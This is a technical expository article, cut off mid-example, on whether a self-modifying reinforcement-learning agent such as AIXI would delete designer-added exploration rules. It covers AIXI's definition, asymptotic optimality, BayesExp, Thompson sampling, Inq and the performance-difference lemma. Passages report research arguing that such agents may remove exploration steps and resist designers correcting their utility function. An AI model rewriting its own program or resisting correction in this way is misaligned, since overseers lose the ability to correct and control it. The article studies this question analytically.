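# Would an agent remove its own exploration steps? Self-modification and the expected utility of AIXI with and without exploration

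## The question and the argument for removal

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn to act in an unknown environment by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Every such agent faces a trade-off between exploiting, which means taking the action that looks best on present evidence, and exploring, which means trying something else to find out what happens. Leike (2016) explained in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that explores gives up immediate reward and may fall into a trap, a bad situation that it can never leave. But it may also find something better and benefit from it for a long time.

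Designers often make an agent explore by adding an exploration step, a rule that makes the agent take an action other than the one it rates best, whatever that action's expected utility. In the simplest version, ε-exploration, the agent acts at random with a small probability ε at every step. By the agent's own estimates, such a rule usually lowers its expected utility, so an agent that could rewrite its own program would seem to have a reason to delete the rule. If it would do so, exploration steps are a poor remedy for agents that settle too early on a wrong picture of the world, because the steps last only until the agent learns how to remove them.

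### Actions, beliefs and value

In the formal setting, an agent and its environment interact in a loop. At time step t the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and step t + 1 begins. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far. In Leike's example, the agent is a robot. Its actions are the movements of its motors and the data packets it sends, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The ideas below need only a simpler example, an agent that eats out every evening. Its action is the choice of restaurant, its observation is what it sees there, and its reward is the quality of the meal.

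A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history. "Go back to wherever the best meal so far came from" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". An environment gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward for every history and action.

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment before the agent has observed anything. Suppose there are two restaurants, one known and one unknown. The known one serves a meal worth 0.6 every evening. The unknown one is either excellent, with meals worth 1, or bad, with meals worth 0.2, and the agent's prior gives the excellent case a probability of 1/4.

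Observations turn the prior into a posterior. Say the agent walks past the unknown restaurant at eight o'clock and sees an empty dining room. An excellent restaurant would be empty at that hour with probability 0.1, a bad one with probability 0.6. Bayes' rule then gives the excellent case a posterior probability of

(0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.6) = 1/19,

or about 5 per cent.

Rewards over an endless future can add up to infinity, so the agent gives later rewards less weight. Under geometric discounting, a reward k steps ahead has the weight γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step ahead counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now, and the first 44 steps have 99 per cent of the total weight. Leike calls such a span the effective horizon.

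The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward from a given history, on a scale from 0 to 1:

V = (1 − γ) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀ is tonight's reward, r₁ tomorrow's, and E stands for the expectation. The factor 1 − γ does the scaling. Eating at the known restaurant for ever has a value of 0.6.

The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest average value across possible environments, weighted by the agent's own beliefs. AIXI is a theoretical agent, proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, that no computer could run exactly. It is the Bayes-optimal agent whose prior covers all computable environments and favours simple ones.

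### Two reasons to visit the unknown restaurant

An agent that has not seen the empty dining room still assigns probability 1/4 to "excellent", so its expected reward from one dinner at the unknown restaurant is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. This is less than the 0.6 from the restaurant it knows, so an agent that cared only about tonight would choose the known restaurant.

But after one visit the agent knows how good the new restaurant is, and it can use that knowledge on every later evening. If the meal is excellent, the agent keeps coming back and gets a value of 1. If the meal is bad, it returns to the known restaurant from the next evening on, for a value of 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.56. Weighted by the prior, the plan "try it once, then go wherever is better" has a value of 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.56 = 0.67. This is more than 0.6, so the Bayes-optimal policy is to try the new restaurant.

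Exploration for information value means trying an action because what it may reveal raises expected utility. It needs no added rule. AIXI explores only in this way, and the web essay *emergent exploration* makes the same point with a small example in which AIXI tries an unfamiliar state because doing so is optimal given its beliefs. In that example, the agent stops exploring only if it looks no more than one step ahead.

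For the agent that did see the empty dining room, the same sum with a probability of 1/19 comes to about 0.583, which is less than 0.6. So this agent eats at the known restaurant tonight. If no other news reaches it, it eats there forever and never finds out whether the unknown restaurant is excellent. Leike described the general problem, which is that an agent can learn the value of the policy it follows but gets no evidence about what would have happened if it had acted otherwise.

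An exploration step is meant for this kind of agent. Suppose the designer adds the line "on the second evening, go to the unknown restaurant, whatever the estimates are". The agent goes, although it rates going at 0.583 and staying away at 0.6. The agent that never saw the empty room makes the same visit because its calculation favours going. For this agent, a rule overrides the calculation, though a bystander could not tell the two visits apart.

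Other exploration schemes override the agent's choice more often or less bluntly. Under ε-exploration, the overrides never end. If the agent has eaten at the unknown restaurant and knows it is bad, it has nothing left to learn there. But if the rule still sends it there one evening in ten, the value of its policy is 0.56 when it could be 0.6. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random from the posterior and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. The agent with the 1/19 posterior would draw "excellent" one time in nineteen and try the restaurant.

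### Actions that change the agent

In the loop described so far, the agent is separate from its environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike noted that this "dualistic" picture is accurate for a program playing chess or Go but often false for agents in the real world, which are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems such agents raise, treats the agent as a physical system whose parts can be changed, including by the agent itself.

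Self-modification is an action that changes the policy the agent will follow later. It can be deliberate, as when a humanoid robot plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its own code, or accidental, as when a Mars rover runs into a rock and damages its computer. Both examples come from *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016). In the paper's model, every action does something in the world and also chooses the policy that will pick the next action. An agent that chooses its present policy again has not modified itself. For the restaurant agent, one possible action on the first evening is "eat at the known restaurant, and keep the present policy", and another is "eat at the known restaurant, and from tomorrow follow the policy without the second-evening rule".

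Everitt and colleagues assumed that the agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately overstates what a real agent could do. In their model, the agent chooses policies by name, most naturally by program text, because a set of actions that contained every policy would have to be larger than itself. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a closely related model, in which a self-modifying agent responds to each history with an action and a successor agent, and changes itself only for a strict gain in value.

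Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. A policy already fixes what the agent will do after every possible history, so an agent that visits a restaurant less often as it has more bad meals there may be following the same policy throughout. Everitt and colleagues made this point about Q-learning and SARSA, two standard learning algorithms whose choices change as they learn. Likewise, if a designer programs an agent's exploration rate to fall over time, the agent does not delete any part of its policy when the rate falls.

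### Where the argument comes from

The argument appears in two places, briefly in both.

In the earlier paper, Everitt and colleagues mainly studied whether an agent would tamper with its own goals. They used utility, which can be any function of the history with values from 0 to 1. In the special case where utility equals the latest reward, "expected utility" and "value" differ only in scale. The "realistic" agent does best in their analysis. It predicts how its modifications will affect its later actions and judges the future by its current utility function. They proved that such an agent makes only harmless changes to itself if its first policy is optimal.

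They then listed cases in which this steadfastness is unwelcome. If the designers got the utility function wrong and want to correct it, the agent will resist. If they want the utility function to change as the agent learns, the agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn. The last case is exploration. Bayes-optimal agents may explore too little and get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Designers can fix that with ε-exploration or Thompson sampling, but since these schemes typically lower expected utility, "realistic agents may self-modify into non-exploring agents". They make this argument in four sentences, qualify the main claim with "typically" and "may", and give no theorem to support it.

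The other place is *Musings on Exploration*, which Diffractor posted on LessWrong on 3 April 2018. Diffractor is Alex Appel, whom the Alignment Forum credits under that username as first author of *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025). Appel called the post polemical and "plausibly flawed in some places".

The argument was aimed at a branch of decision theory in which an agent reasons about its own actions much as it reasons about any other fact. If such an agent is certain it will not take some action, its guesses about what the action would lead to can be arbitrarily bad, because it never takes the action and never finds out. Theorists had therefore given these agents exploration steps. In one design, if the agent becomes sufficiently certain it will not take an action, it takes that action.

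Appel objected to exploration steps for two reasons. The first was that they are dangerous, because some actions, such as flying downward when already close to the ground, are not worth trying even once. The second was that they make the agent's decision-making awkwardly inconsistent, because it maximises expected utility except during exploration steps. Appel predicted that every agent built with such a step would remove it from its own program as it matured, because the step could end in catastrophe.

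The post then applies this point to AIXI. Appel wrote that, under AIXI's probabilities over environments at some finite time, AIXI's policy has a higher expected utility than the policy of AIXI with added exploration, which follows AIXI except when an exploration step overrides it. Appel still thought an agent should try something new when it believes that the action will not lead into a trap and that the value of the information will outweigh the temporary loss. The restaurant agent with the prior of 1/4 behaves this way.

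Everitt and colleagues had said that realistic agents *may* remove their exploration. Appel went further and expected any agent with an exploration step to remove it, using AIXI as the worked example.

### The argument in four premises

Neither text states the steps from "exploration lowers expected utility" to "the agent deletes the exploration step". The full argument needs four premises.

1. Added exploration lowers expected utility by the agent's own beliefs.
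2. The agent judges a change to its policy by those same beliefs.
3. The agent foresees that its later self will explore if the exploration step stays in place.
4. The agent can delete the step and still judge its options afterwards.

Therefore the agent deletes the step.

The restaurant agent illustrates the role of each premise. On the first evening, the agent has seen the empty dining room, and the rule will send it to the unknown restaurant tomorrow. Under Premise 1, the policy's value from tomorrow on is 0.583 with the rule and 0.6 without it. Under Premise 2, the decision depends on these values. A food critic who knew the unknown restaurant to be excellent would assign the policy with the rule a value of 1, but this doesn't affect the decision because the agent is the one editing the program.

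Premise 3 requires the agent to expect that the rule will fire. If it expected its later self to choose the best-rated restaurant every evening, it would predict 0.6 with or without the rule, and would have nothing to gain by deleting it.

Premise 4 requires that the agent be able to remove the rule, and that its estimate for the unknown restaurant remain meaningful once it is sure it will never eat there. A commenter on Appel's post raised the second requirement using the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it has proved it will not take. The commenter wrote that an agent might see that without the chicken rule it could no longer reason about the consequences of alternative actions.

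For premise 1, "AIXI and its versions with added exploration" defines the policies, "Expected utility with and without the exploration step" compares them, and "Irreversible mistakes and exploration by a mentor" covers losses an agent cannot recover. "Whose beliefs make the comparison" covers premise 2. "Whether the agent foresees its own exploration" covers premise 3, and "Learning algorithms that can change their exploration rate" covers the same premise for algorithms that people can run. "Exploration as a way to judge actions not taken" covers premise 4. "When an agent would keep or add exploration" returns to premise 1 and discusses possible conditions under which it would be false.

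## AIXI and its versions with added exploration

The first premise of the removal argument compares two policies, AIXI and AIXI with an added exploration step. AIXI has an exact definition, but "an exploration step" can refer to any of several proposals, which override the agent's choice at different times and achieve different things.

### The definition of AIXI

AIXI's beliefs take the form of one large weighted average. Let ν (nu) stand for a possible environment, aₖ for the agent's action at step k, and eₖ for the response at that step, which is an observation together with a reward. Given the actions, every environment assigns a probability to each sequence of responses. AIXI averages those probabilities over all computable environments:

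ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) × ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ).

Here w(ν) is the prior probability of ν, and the sum runs over all the environments. The result, ξ (xi), is called the mixture. It gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history, so formally it is also an environment. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also writes AIXI as AIξ, since the "XI" stands for ξ.

The weights favour simpler environments. Usually w(ν) is proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. These lengths depend on the programming language, which the definition does not specify. With a bad choice of language, which gives a "dogmatic prior", AIXI may never explore.

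The value of a policy π in an environment ν, after a history h that ends just before step t, is

V(π, ν, h) = (1/Γₜ) × E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂rₜ₊₂ + …].

In this formula rₖ is the reward at step k, γₖ is the weight the agent gives to that reward, and E is the expectation when π acts in ν from h onwards. Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + … is the total weight of the rewards still to come. Dividing by Γₜ keeps values on the same scale from 0 to 1 at every step. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that without this division the value of every policy would shrink to zero as time passed, making any statement about the long run trivially true. Under geometric discounting γₖ = γᵏ, so Γₜ = γᵗ/(1 − γ) and the formula reduces to the earlier one with the factor 1 − γ.

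AIXI is the policy that maximises V(π, ξ, h) after every history h. A policy's value in ξ is the posterior-weighted average of its values in the individual environments, so maximising it is the same as being Bayes-optimal for the prior w. To choose an action, AIXI averages over the responses that ξ predicts for each candidate, picks the best next action for each response, and repeats this for later steps. Because AIXI picks a next action separately for each response, its later choices can depend on what it has seen by then. This is why the plan "try the new restaurant once, then go wherever is better" could score 0.67 when a single dinner there was worth only 0.4.

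Nothing in this calculation involves chance. Apart from ties, which AIXI may break in any way, the history alone determines the action.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, describe AIXI's exploration for information value as implicit because it follows from maximising expected reward, without a bonus for novelty. They write that AIXI "naturally stops exploring" once it is certain enough about its environment. They call AIXI optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, though another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

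### Two standards for the long run

Whether AIXI stops too early depends on what one expects of it. No agent can act perfectly from the first step in an environment it does not know, but one can ask that it get there eventually. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, made this precise in two ways. Let μ (mu) be the true environment, and let the gap at step t be the difference between the best value still attainable in μ and the value of the agent's own policy:

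gapₜ = V*(μ, h) − V(π, μ, h).

V* is the highest value that any policy could reach from history h. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if the gap between V* and the policy's own value goes to zero with probability 1, whichever environment in the class is the true one. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gaps over steps 1 to t goes to zero with probability 1. The weak standard allows infinitely many bad mistakes, as long as the fraction of steps they take up goes to zero.

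An example from Cohen and colleagues has two levers. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and the other gives the same reward with probability 1/3. Suppose an agent pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better lever at all other steps. It pulls the worse lever only 20 times in its first million steps, so it meets the weak standard. It fails the strong one because the gap rises to at least 0.033 (with γ = 0.9) at each of those steps, however late the step comes.

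Both standards measure the agent against the best value attainable from where it is now. An agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from inside the trap. Lattimore and Hutter thought this was unavoidable for learning in environments that allow irreversible mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) treats it as a reason to doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion.

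### What AIXI learns, and where it stops

AIXI learns the value of the policy it follows. Leike proved that for any policy π and any true environment μ in the class, the estimate V(π, ξ, h) and the true value V(π, μ, h) converge with probability 1 on the histories that π itself produces. The proof uses the fact that ξ contains μ with a positive weight w(μ), so ξ assigns every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ assigns it. This makes the predictions of ξ converge to those of μ along the path the agent takes, but the two may still differ on paths it does not take.

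Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 and revisited the result in 2013. As Leike presents it, the proof uses the fact that AIXI learns its own value to show that AIXI stops exploring.

In an example environment μ, an agent receives a reward of 1/2 for every step it stays in a home state. If it leaves, it takes a detour with no reward and then returns home. Later detours are longer, because a detour that starts at step t lasts until at most a fraction 1/t of the discount weight remains. With γ = 0.9, the detour takes 44 steps at t = 100 and 66 steps at t = 1,000. The value of leaving at step t is therefore at most 1/t.

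Suppose that AIXI left home infinitely often. Since its estimates of its own value become accurate, its estimates at the moments of leaving would have to approach zero. But the environment μ is deterministic and consistent with every response so far, so its posterior weight never drops below w(μ). Staying home forever is worth 1/2 in μ, so AIXI must estimate the value of staying home as at least w(μ)/2. Its best plan can't have a lower estimated value, which contradicts the estimates approaching zero. Therefore, after some step t₀, AIXI never leaves home.

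A second environment behaves exactly like μ up to t₀, but from then on leaving gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI sees the same history there and stays home. It gets 1/2 when it could get 1, so the gap is 1/2 at every step after t₀. This violates both the weak and the strong standard.

Orseau called this the "good enough effect". The theorem covers every Bayes-optimal policy whose prior gives positive weight to all computable environments, so a different choice of positive weights w(ν) does not help. AIXI still considers it possible that leaving gives a reward of 1. The second environment is also deterministic and fits everything AIXI has seen, so AIXI gives it at least its original probability. AIXI stays home because it estimates that finding out would lose more reward than it would gain. The "sufficient certainty" in Genewein and colleagues' description is therefore certainty about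 the value of staying home, which AIXI can have while remaining unsure about everything else.

Bayes-optimal agents can do better in smaller classes of environments. Leike cites a result by Hutter for finite environments in which the agent can always get back to any state. A Bayes-optimal policy with a prior over only those environments is strongly asymptotically optimal in them, provided its effective horizon keeps growing. Leike also draws a more general lesson from Hutter's work, that AIXI learns to act optimally from a history produced by another policy if that policy explores enough. This suggests keeping AIXI's planning and adding exploration from outside.

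### How the exploring versions decide when to explore

The survey *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) lists half a dozen variants of AIXI proposed to address its shortcomings. Any variant that aims at asymptotic optimality has to keep exploring forever, for an entire effective horizon at a time. Leike illustrated this with a path that may open at some unknown time. The agent has to keep trying the path because it may open after any given attempt, and each attempt has to be long because the reward may lie at the far end.

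ε-exploration with a fixed ε never quite closes the gap, so one might let ε fall, say to 1/t at step t. That works for levers with constant odds. In general environments it can fail, as Cohen and colleagues noted, because some facts may be observable only at ever rarer moments. Suppose the agent can learn something only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its chances of exploring at those steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16…, which add up to 1, so over an infinite life it explores at such a step once on average, and with a probability of about 0.29 it never does. If ε falls more slowly, the same problem arises with rarer events. A falling ε also makes long paths hard to explore. With ε = 1/t and two actions, the chance that random choices carry the agent two steps down an unpromising path around step t is roughly 1/(4t²), and over all time these chances add up to less than 1/2.

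BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores when there is enough left to learn. It measures learning by information gain, which compares the agent's beliefs before and after an observation:

information gain = Σ w(ν | after) × log₂[w(ν | after) / w(ν | before)].

If the observation leaves the beliefs unchanged, the information gain is zero. The designer fixes a series of thresholds that fall slowly towards zero. At each decision, BayesExp calculates how much information it could expect to gain over the coming effective horizon if it only sought information. If this exceeds the current threshold, it seeks information for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step as AIXI would and checks again.

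The restaurant agent that saw the empty dining room gives "excellent" a probability of 1/19. One visit would show whether the restaurant is excellent, for an expected information gain of about 0.30 bits. With a threshold of 1/√t on evening t, BayesExp eats at the known restaurant for eleven evenings. On the twelfth, the threshold drops to 0.29, below the expected gain, and the agent tries the other restaurant. This commits it to seeking information for twelve evenings, but the first dinner provides all the information there is, so the rule allows the agent to eat at either restaurant on the other eleven. After that, the expected gain remains zero and the rule never triggers exploration again.

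BayesExp doesn't consider rewards when deciding whether to explore. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* points out that BayesExp therefore has to take exploratory actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment, follows the best policy for it until an effective horizon has passed, and then draws again. It explores whenever it draws an environment other than the true one, so it needs no separate calculation to decide when to explore. Leike gave an intuition for why this works. If the agent draws an environment that overestimates the rewards of its policy, it receives less than predicted and lowers that environment's weight. An environment that underestimates rewards may not lose weight while the agent follows its policy, but it does when the agent draws a better one and receives more than the first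 environment predicted.

The newest of these agents designed around information gain is Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, built it from "expeditions". For every length m, an expedition is the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain. At each step Inq may take the next action of an expedition that starts now, or of one that would have started up to m − 1 steps ago. It chooses each of these with probability

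min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η (eta) is a constant that the designer sets. With the remaining probability it does what AIXI would do. The first term caps the probabilities at 1/2 for one-step expeditions, 1/12 for two-step ones and 1/36 for three-step ones, so that the total over all lengths and starting points never exceeds 1.

With η = 0.1, the one-step expedition gives the restaurant agent a 3 per cent chance of trying the unknown place each evening, and longer expeditions add to this chance. It falls to zero after the first visit. Unlike BayesExp, Inq never commits to finishing an expedition. To complete a three-step expedition, it has to draw that expedition three times in a row, which happens at most once in about 47,000 attempts.

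### What each version guarantees

The guarantees differ in strength and in how far ahead the agent may look.

| Version | Guarantee | Discounting |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | neither weak nor strong | – |
| Random steps, falling rate | none in general environments | – |
| Random steps, fixed rate (AIQI) | gap eventually stays below a chosen ε | geometric, or falling faster |
| BayesExp | weak asymptotic optimality | effective horizon grows more slowly than t |
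| Thompson sampling | expected gap goes to zero | any |
| Inq | strong asymptotic optimality | effective horizon stays bounded, as with geometric |

Kim and Lee (2026) proved the result for a fixed exploration rate in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. Their proof is for AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. AIQI predicts its future return for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a fixed probability τ (tau) it acts at random. They also suggested adding random steps to Self-AIXI, a variant that learns to predict its own actions as well as the environment, and proved a similar result for it. Both proofs need a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the correct one, even though it depends on the agent's own behaviour. Known mathematical constructions satisfy this requirement.

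A fixed rate works because it gives every sequence of actions some chance of happening, so what the agent learns about its own path extends to all short plans. But that chance can be tiny. For γ = 0.9 and a final gap of at most 0.1, the theorem requires τ to be at most 0.001, and the proof has to cover plans about 38 steps long. With two actions, the guaranteed chance of trying a particular plan of that length is below one in 10¹²⁵. The theorem applies only in the limit and doesn't show that the agent would learn in any reasonable time. The same is true of the other guarantees in the table.

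BayesExp's average gap goes to zero because, given a suitable prior, there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so its exploration phases take up less and less of its time. This requires that the effective horizon not grow too fast. If it grew in proportion to t, each phase would take up a fixed share of the agent's life so far, and the average gap would not go to zero.

Thompson sampling meets a third standard, in which the expected gap goes to zero. The agent may still make bad mistakes forever, as long as they become less and less probable. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but the theorem in Leike's thesis is about the expected gap, and he left the weak version open. He showed that the strong version fails with a counterexample in which the agent must keep checking whether a two-step path has opened, because it can never rule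 out that the path will open later. After the first step, turning back has a value of 0.45 (again with γ = 0.9), but the agent has committed itself and takes the second step, so its value is at most 0.405. This happens infinitely often, with a gap of at least 0.045 each time.

### Why Inq can achieve what a proof ruled out

The abstract of Lattimore and Hutter's paper states that no agent can satisfy the strong version of asymptotic optimality, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* lists it as impossible. Inq satisfied it eight years after the first paper. Both theorems are correct because they use different definitions of a policy.

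In the 2011 paper, a policy is a function from histories to single actions, so it cannot randomize, and the proof depends on this. Suppose "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays nothing. With γ = 0.9, an agent about to play "down" three times in a row has a value of at most 0.36, when 0.5 is available. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy can do this only finitely often, so after some step T it never plays three "downs" in a row. Now suppose a second environment is identical except that, after T, the third "down" in a row and every "down" after it pays 1. The policy never reaches these rewards and keeps getting at most 0.5, while an agent that always played "down" would have a value of 0.81.

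A randomised policy avoids this problem because no such T need exist. Suppose an agent plays "down" with probability t^(−1/3) at step t. This probability is 1/10 at step 1,000 and 1/100 at step 1,000,000, so the value lost to exploring goes to zero. Yet the chance of three "downs" in a row is about 1/t, and the sum of 1/t over all steps is infinite, so the agent plays three in a row infinitely often. Halfway through a run, its value is still close to the best available, since it will most likely play "up" next. This is why Inq redraws at every step instead of committing to an expedition. The agent with the falling rate would still miss the rare events described earlier. Inq's exploration probability depends on what is left to learn, so it can rise again when a rare opportunity comes.

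The impossibility proof applies only to deterministic policies, as Leike stressed in 2016, when nobody knew whether a randomised policy could do better. Discounting does not explain the conflict between the proof and Inq's guarantee, because the proof covers every computable discount function, including the geometric one for which Inq succeeds. The choice of environments does not explain it either, because Lattimore and Hutter considered only deterministic computable environments, and Inq's guarantee covers those as well as random ones.

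The scope of the positive results depends on how the agent discounts future rewards. Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no deterministic policy meets even the weak standard with discount weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), which make the effective horizon grow in proportion to time. Thompson sampling's guarantee still holds under this discounting. Cohen and colleagues' proof for Inq does not cover this case, because it requires that the agent not become ever more farsighted as it ages.

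## Expected utility with and without the exploration step

BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq have guarantees about the true environment, whichever one it is. Premise 1 is instead about their expected utility under the agent's own beliefs. For AIXI, this is their value in the mixture ξ, and none of them can have a higher value there than AIXI does. The proof is short, and a slightly longer one gives the exact size of the loss.

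### Why no policy scores higher than AIXI in ξ

Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy can reach in ξ from history h. V* refers to ξ throughout this section, rather than to the true environment μ as in the definition of asymptotic optimality. As Leike noted, some policy reaches this maximum because there are finitely many actions and responses, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount weights have a finite sum.

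Let Q*(h, a) be the value of taking action a now and acting as AIXI from the next step on:

Q*(h, a) = (1/Γₜ) × E[γₜrₜ + Γₜ₊₁V*(h′)].

h′ is the history after action a and the response to it, and E averages over the responses that ξ predicts. Since V*(h′) depends on what the agent has observed by then, Q* already includes the value of the information gained from the action. For the restaurant agent with the prior of 1/4, Q* for the unknown restaurant is 0.67.

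AIXI takes an action with the highest Q*, so V*(h) is the largest of the Q*(h, a). Any other policy π chooses among the same actions, perhaps at random, and then continues in some way that is at best as good as AIXI's. Its value is therefore an average of numbers, none of which exceeds V*(h). This gives the optimality inequality:

V(AIXI, ξ, h) = V*(h) ≥ V(π, ξ, h) for every policy π and every history h.

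AIXI with added exploration is one of these policies, so its expected utility cannot be higher than AIXI's. This follows from the definition of AIXI and would hold for any other prior, provided that the same prior is used to define the agent and to calculate both expected utilities.

The inequality holds after every history, so it applies to an agent that has already been acting for a while when it considers deleting its exploration step. In *Musings on Exploration*, Appel accordingly made the claim for AIXI's probabilities "at some finite time". Leike pointed out that a Bayes-optimal agent does not change its plan for a history when it reaches that history. This requires consistent discounting, meaning that the reward at step k has the weight γₖ whether the agent evaluates it at step 1 or at step k − 1. Without that consistency, an agent could want to rewrite its later self even if neither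 version had an exploration step.

### The size of the loss

Call V*(h) − Q*(h, a) the shortfall of action a. It is zero for the best action and positive for any action the agent rates lower. The loss from following π instead of AIXI is the discounted sum of the shortfalls of the actions that π takes:

V*(hₜ) − V(π, ξ, hₜ) = (1/Γₜ) × E[sum over k ≥ t of Γₖ × (V*(hₖ) − Q*(hₖ, aₖ))].

The expectation covers the histories that arise when the exploring policy π acts in ξ. To derive the formula, multiply the definition of Q* by Γₖ. On average,

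Γₖ × shortfall at step k = ΓₖV*(hₖ) − γₖrₖ − Γₖ₊₁V*(hₖ₊₁).

Now add these equations for all steps from t to some later step m. The term Γₖ₊₁V*(hₖ₊₁) appears with a minus sign at step k and with a plus sign at step k + 1, so all such terms cancel except the first and the last. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. It leaves

ΓₜV*(hₜ) − E[γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] − E[Γₘ₊₁V*(hₘ₊₁)].

As m grows, the last term goes to zero, because V* is at most 1 and the remaining discount weight vanishes. The middle term approaches Γₜ times the value of π. Dividing by Γₜ gives the formula.

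Reinforcement learning researchers know this result as the performance difference lemma. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives the same telescoping proof for environments in which the current state contains everything relevant about the past. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state the lemma. In general, the lemma compares any two policies, and the terms of the sum can have either sign. Here one policy is optimal, so no term can favour the other. An exploration step that loses value can't make up for it later, because Q* already includes any gain the agent expects from what it learns.

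Under geometric discounting, Γₖ/Γₜ is γᵏ⁻ᵗ, so the restaurant agent's loss is easy to calculate. After seeing the empty dining room, the agent rates the known restaurant at 0.6 and the unknown one at 0.583, a difference of 0.017. If the rule sends it to the unknown restaurant on the second evening, the loss discounted to the first evening is 0.9 × 0.017, or about 0.015.

Thompson sampling can lose much more with the same beliefs, because it commits to one policy for many steps. Suppose the agent draws the environment in which the unknown restaurant is excellent and follows the best policy for that environment for 44 evenings. The first dinner has the same shortfall of 0.017. With probability 18/19 the meal is bad, and the agent then goes back for 43 more dinners that it knows will be bad, each with a shortfall of 0.04. Discounted and weighted by that probability, these dinners add about 0.337,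 bringing the total loss after such a draw to 0.354, about twenty times the loss from a single visit. The agent makes this draw with probability 1/19, so the expected loss from one draw is about 0.019.

If the agent follows AIXI except with probability ε at each step, and no action has a shortfall above Δ, the loss from ε-exploration is at most εΔ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.01, even if Δ is 1, its largest possible value. The bound is exact for the agent that knows the unknown restaurant is bad but still goes there one evening in ten. Its loss is 0.1 × 0.04/0.1 = 0.04, the difference between 0.6 and 0.56.

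### When the loss is zero, and when it is merely small

The formula also implies that exploration does not reduce expected utility exactly when every shortfall that the exploring policy has a positive probability of incurring is zero, ignoring steps with zero discount weight. This can happen in two ways.

The exploration step might pick only actions that are already optimal. A rule that makes the agent visit the unknown restaurant on the first evening has no effect on the agent with the prior of 1/4, which would go there anyway. Two or more actions may also tie for the highest Q*. AIXI may break such a tie at random, as Leike notes, so an exploration step that only picks among tied actions gives another version of AIXI with exactly the same value. Under a specially built prior, all actions can tie.

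The optimality inequality alone therefore does not prove Appel's claim that AIXI's expected utility is *greater* than that of AIXI with added exploration. The inequality is strict only if the exploration step has a positive probability of choosing an action that the agent rates below the best. Everitt and colleagues more carefully write that exploration schemes "typically" lower expected utility, which allows for exceptions. These exceptions are of little help to a designer, because exploration can correct an agent's wrong belief that an action is bad only if it sometimes makes the agent take an action it rates as worse.

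The loss can be very small without being zero. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI, their agent with a fixed exploration rate, eventually comes within a chosen ε of V* both in the true environment and in ξ. The guarantee for the true environment implies the one for ξ. An agent that knew the true environment could do at least as well as one that had to hedge between several, so V*(h) in ξ is at most the posterior-weighted average of the best values in the individual environments. The loss in ξ is therefore at most the posterior-weighted average of the gaps between the best value and the agent's value in each environment. If the gap eventually falls below ε whichever environment is true, the loss does too. The same reasoning applies to Inq for every ε, so its loss goes to zero wherever its guarantee of strong asymptotic optimality holds.

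In Everitt and colleagues' model, rewriting the policy does not itself reduce expected utility, so even a small loss from exploration gives the agent a reason to remove the exploration step. If rewriting did reduce expected utility, the agent would have a reason to remove the step only if exploration reduced it by more.

### An agent that stops exploring

Cohen and colleagues gave an example in which a Bayes-optimal agent first explores and later stops. The agent has two actions. The safe one always pays 1/2. The other pays nothing before some step i and 1 from step i on, but the agent doesn't know i, and it may be that the better reward never comes. The prior gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and each i = 0, 1, 2, … a probability of

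1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)).

This is 1/4 for i = 0, 1/12 for i = 1 and 1/24 for i = 2. The discount factor is 0.9 and the first step is step 0.

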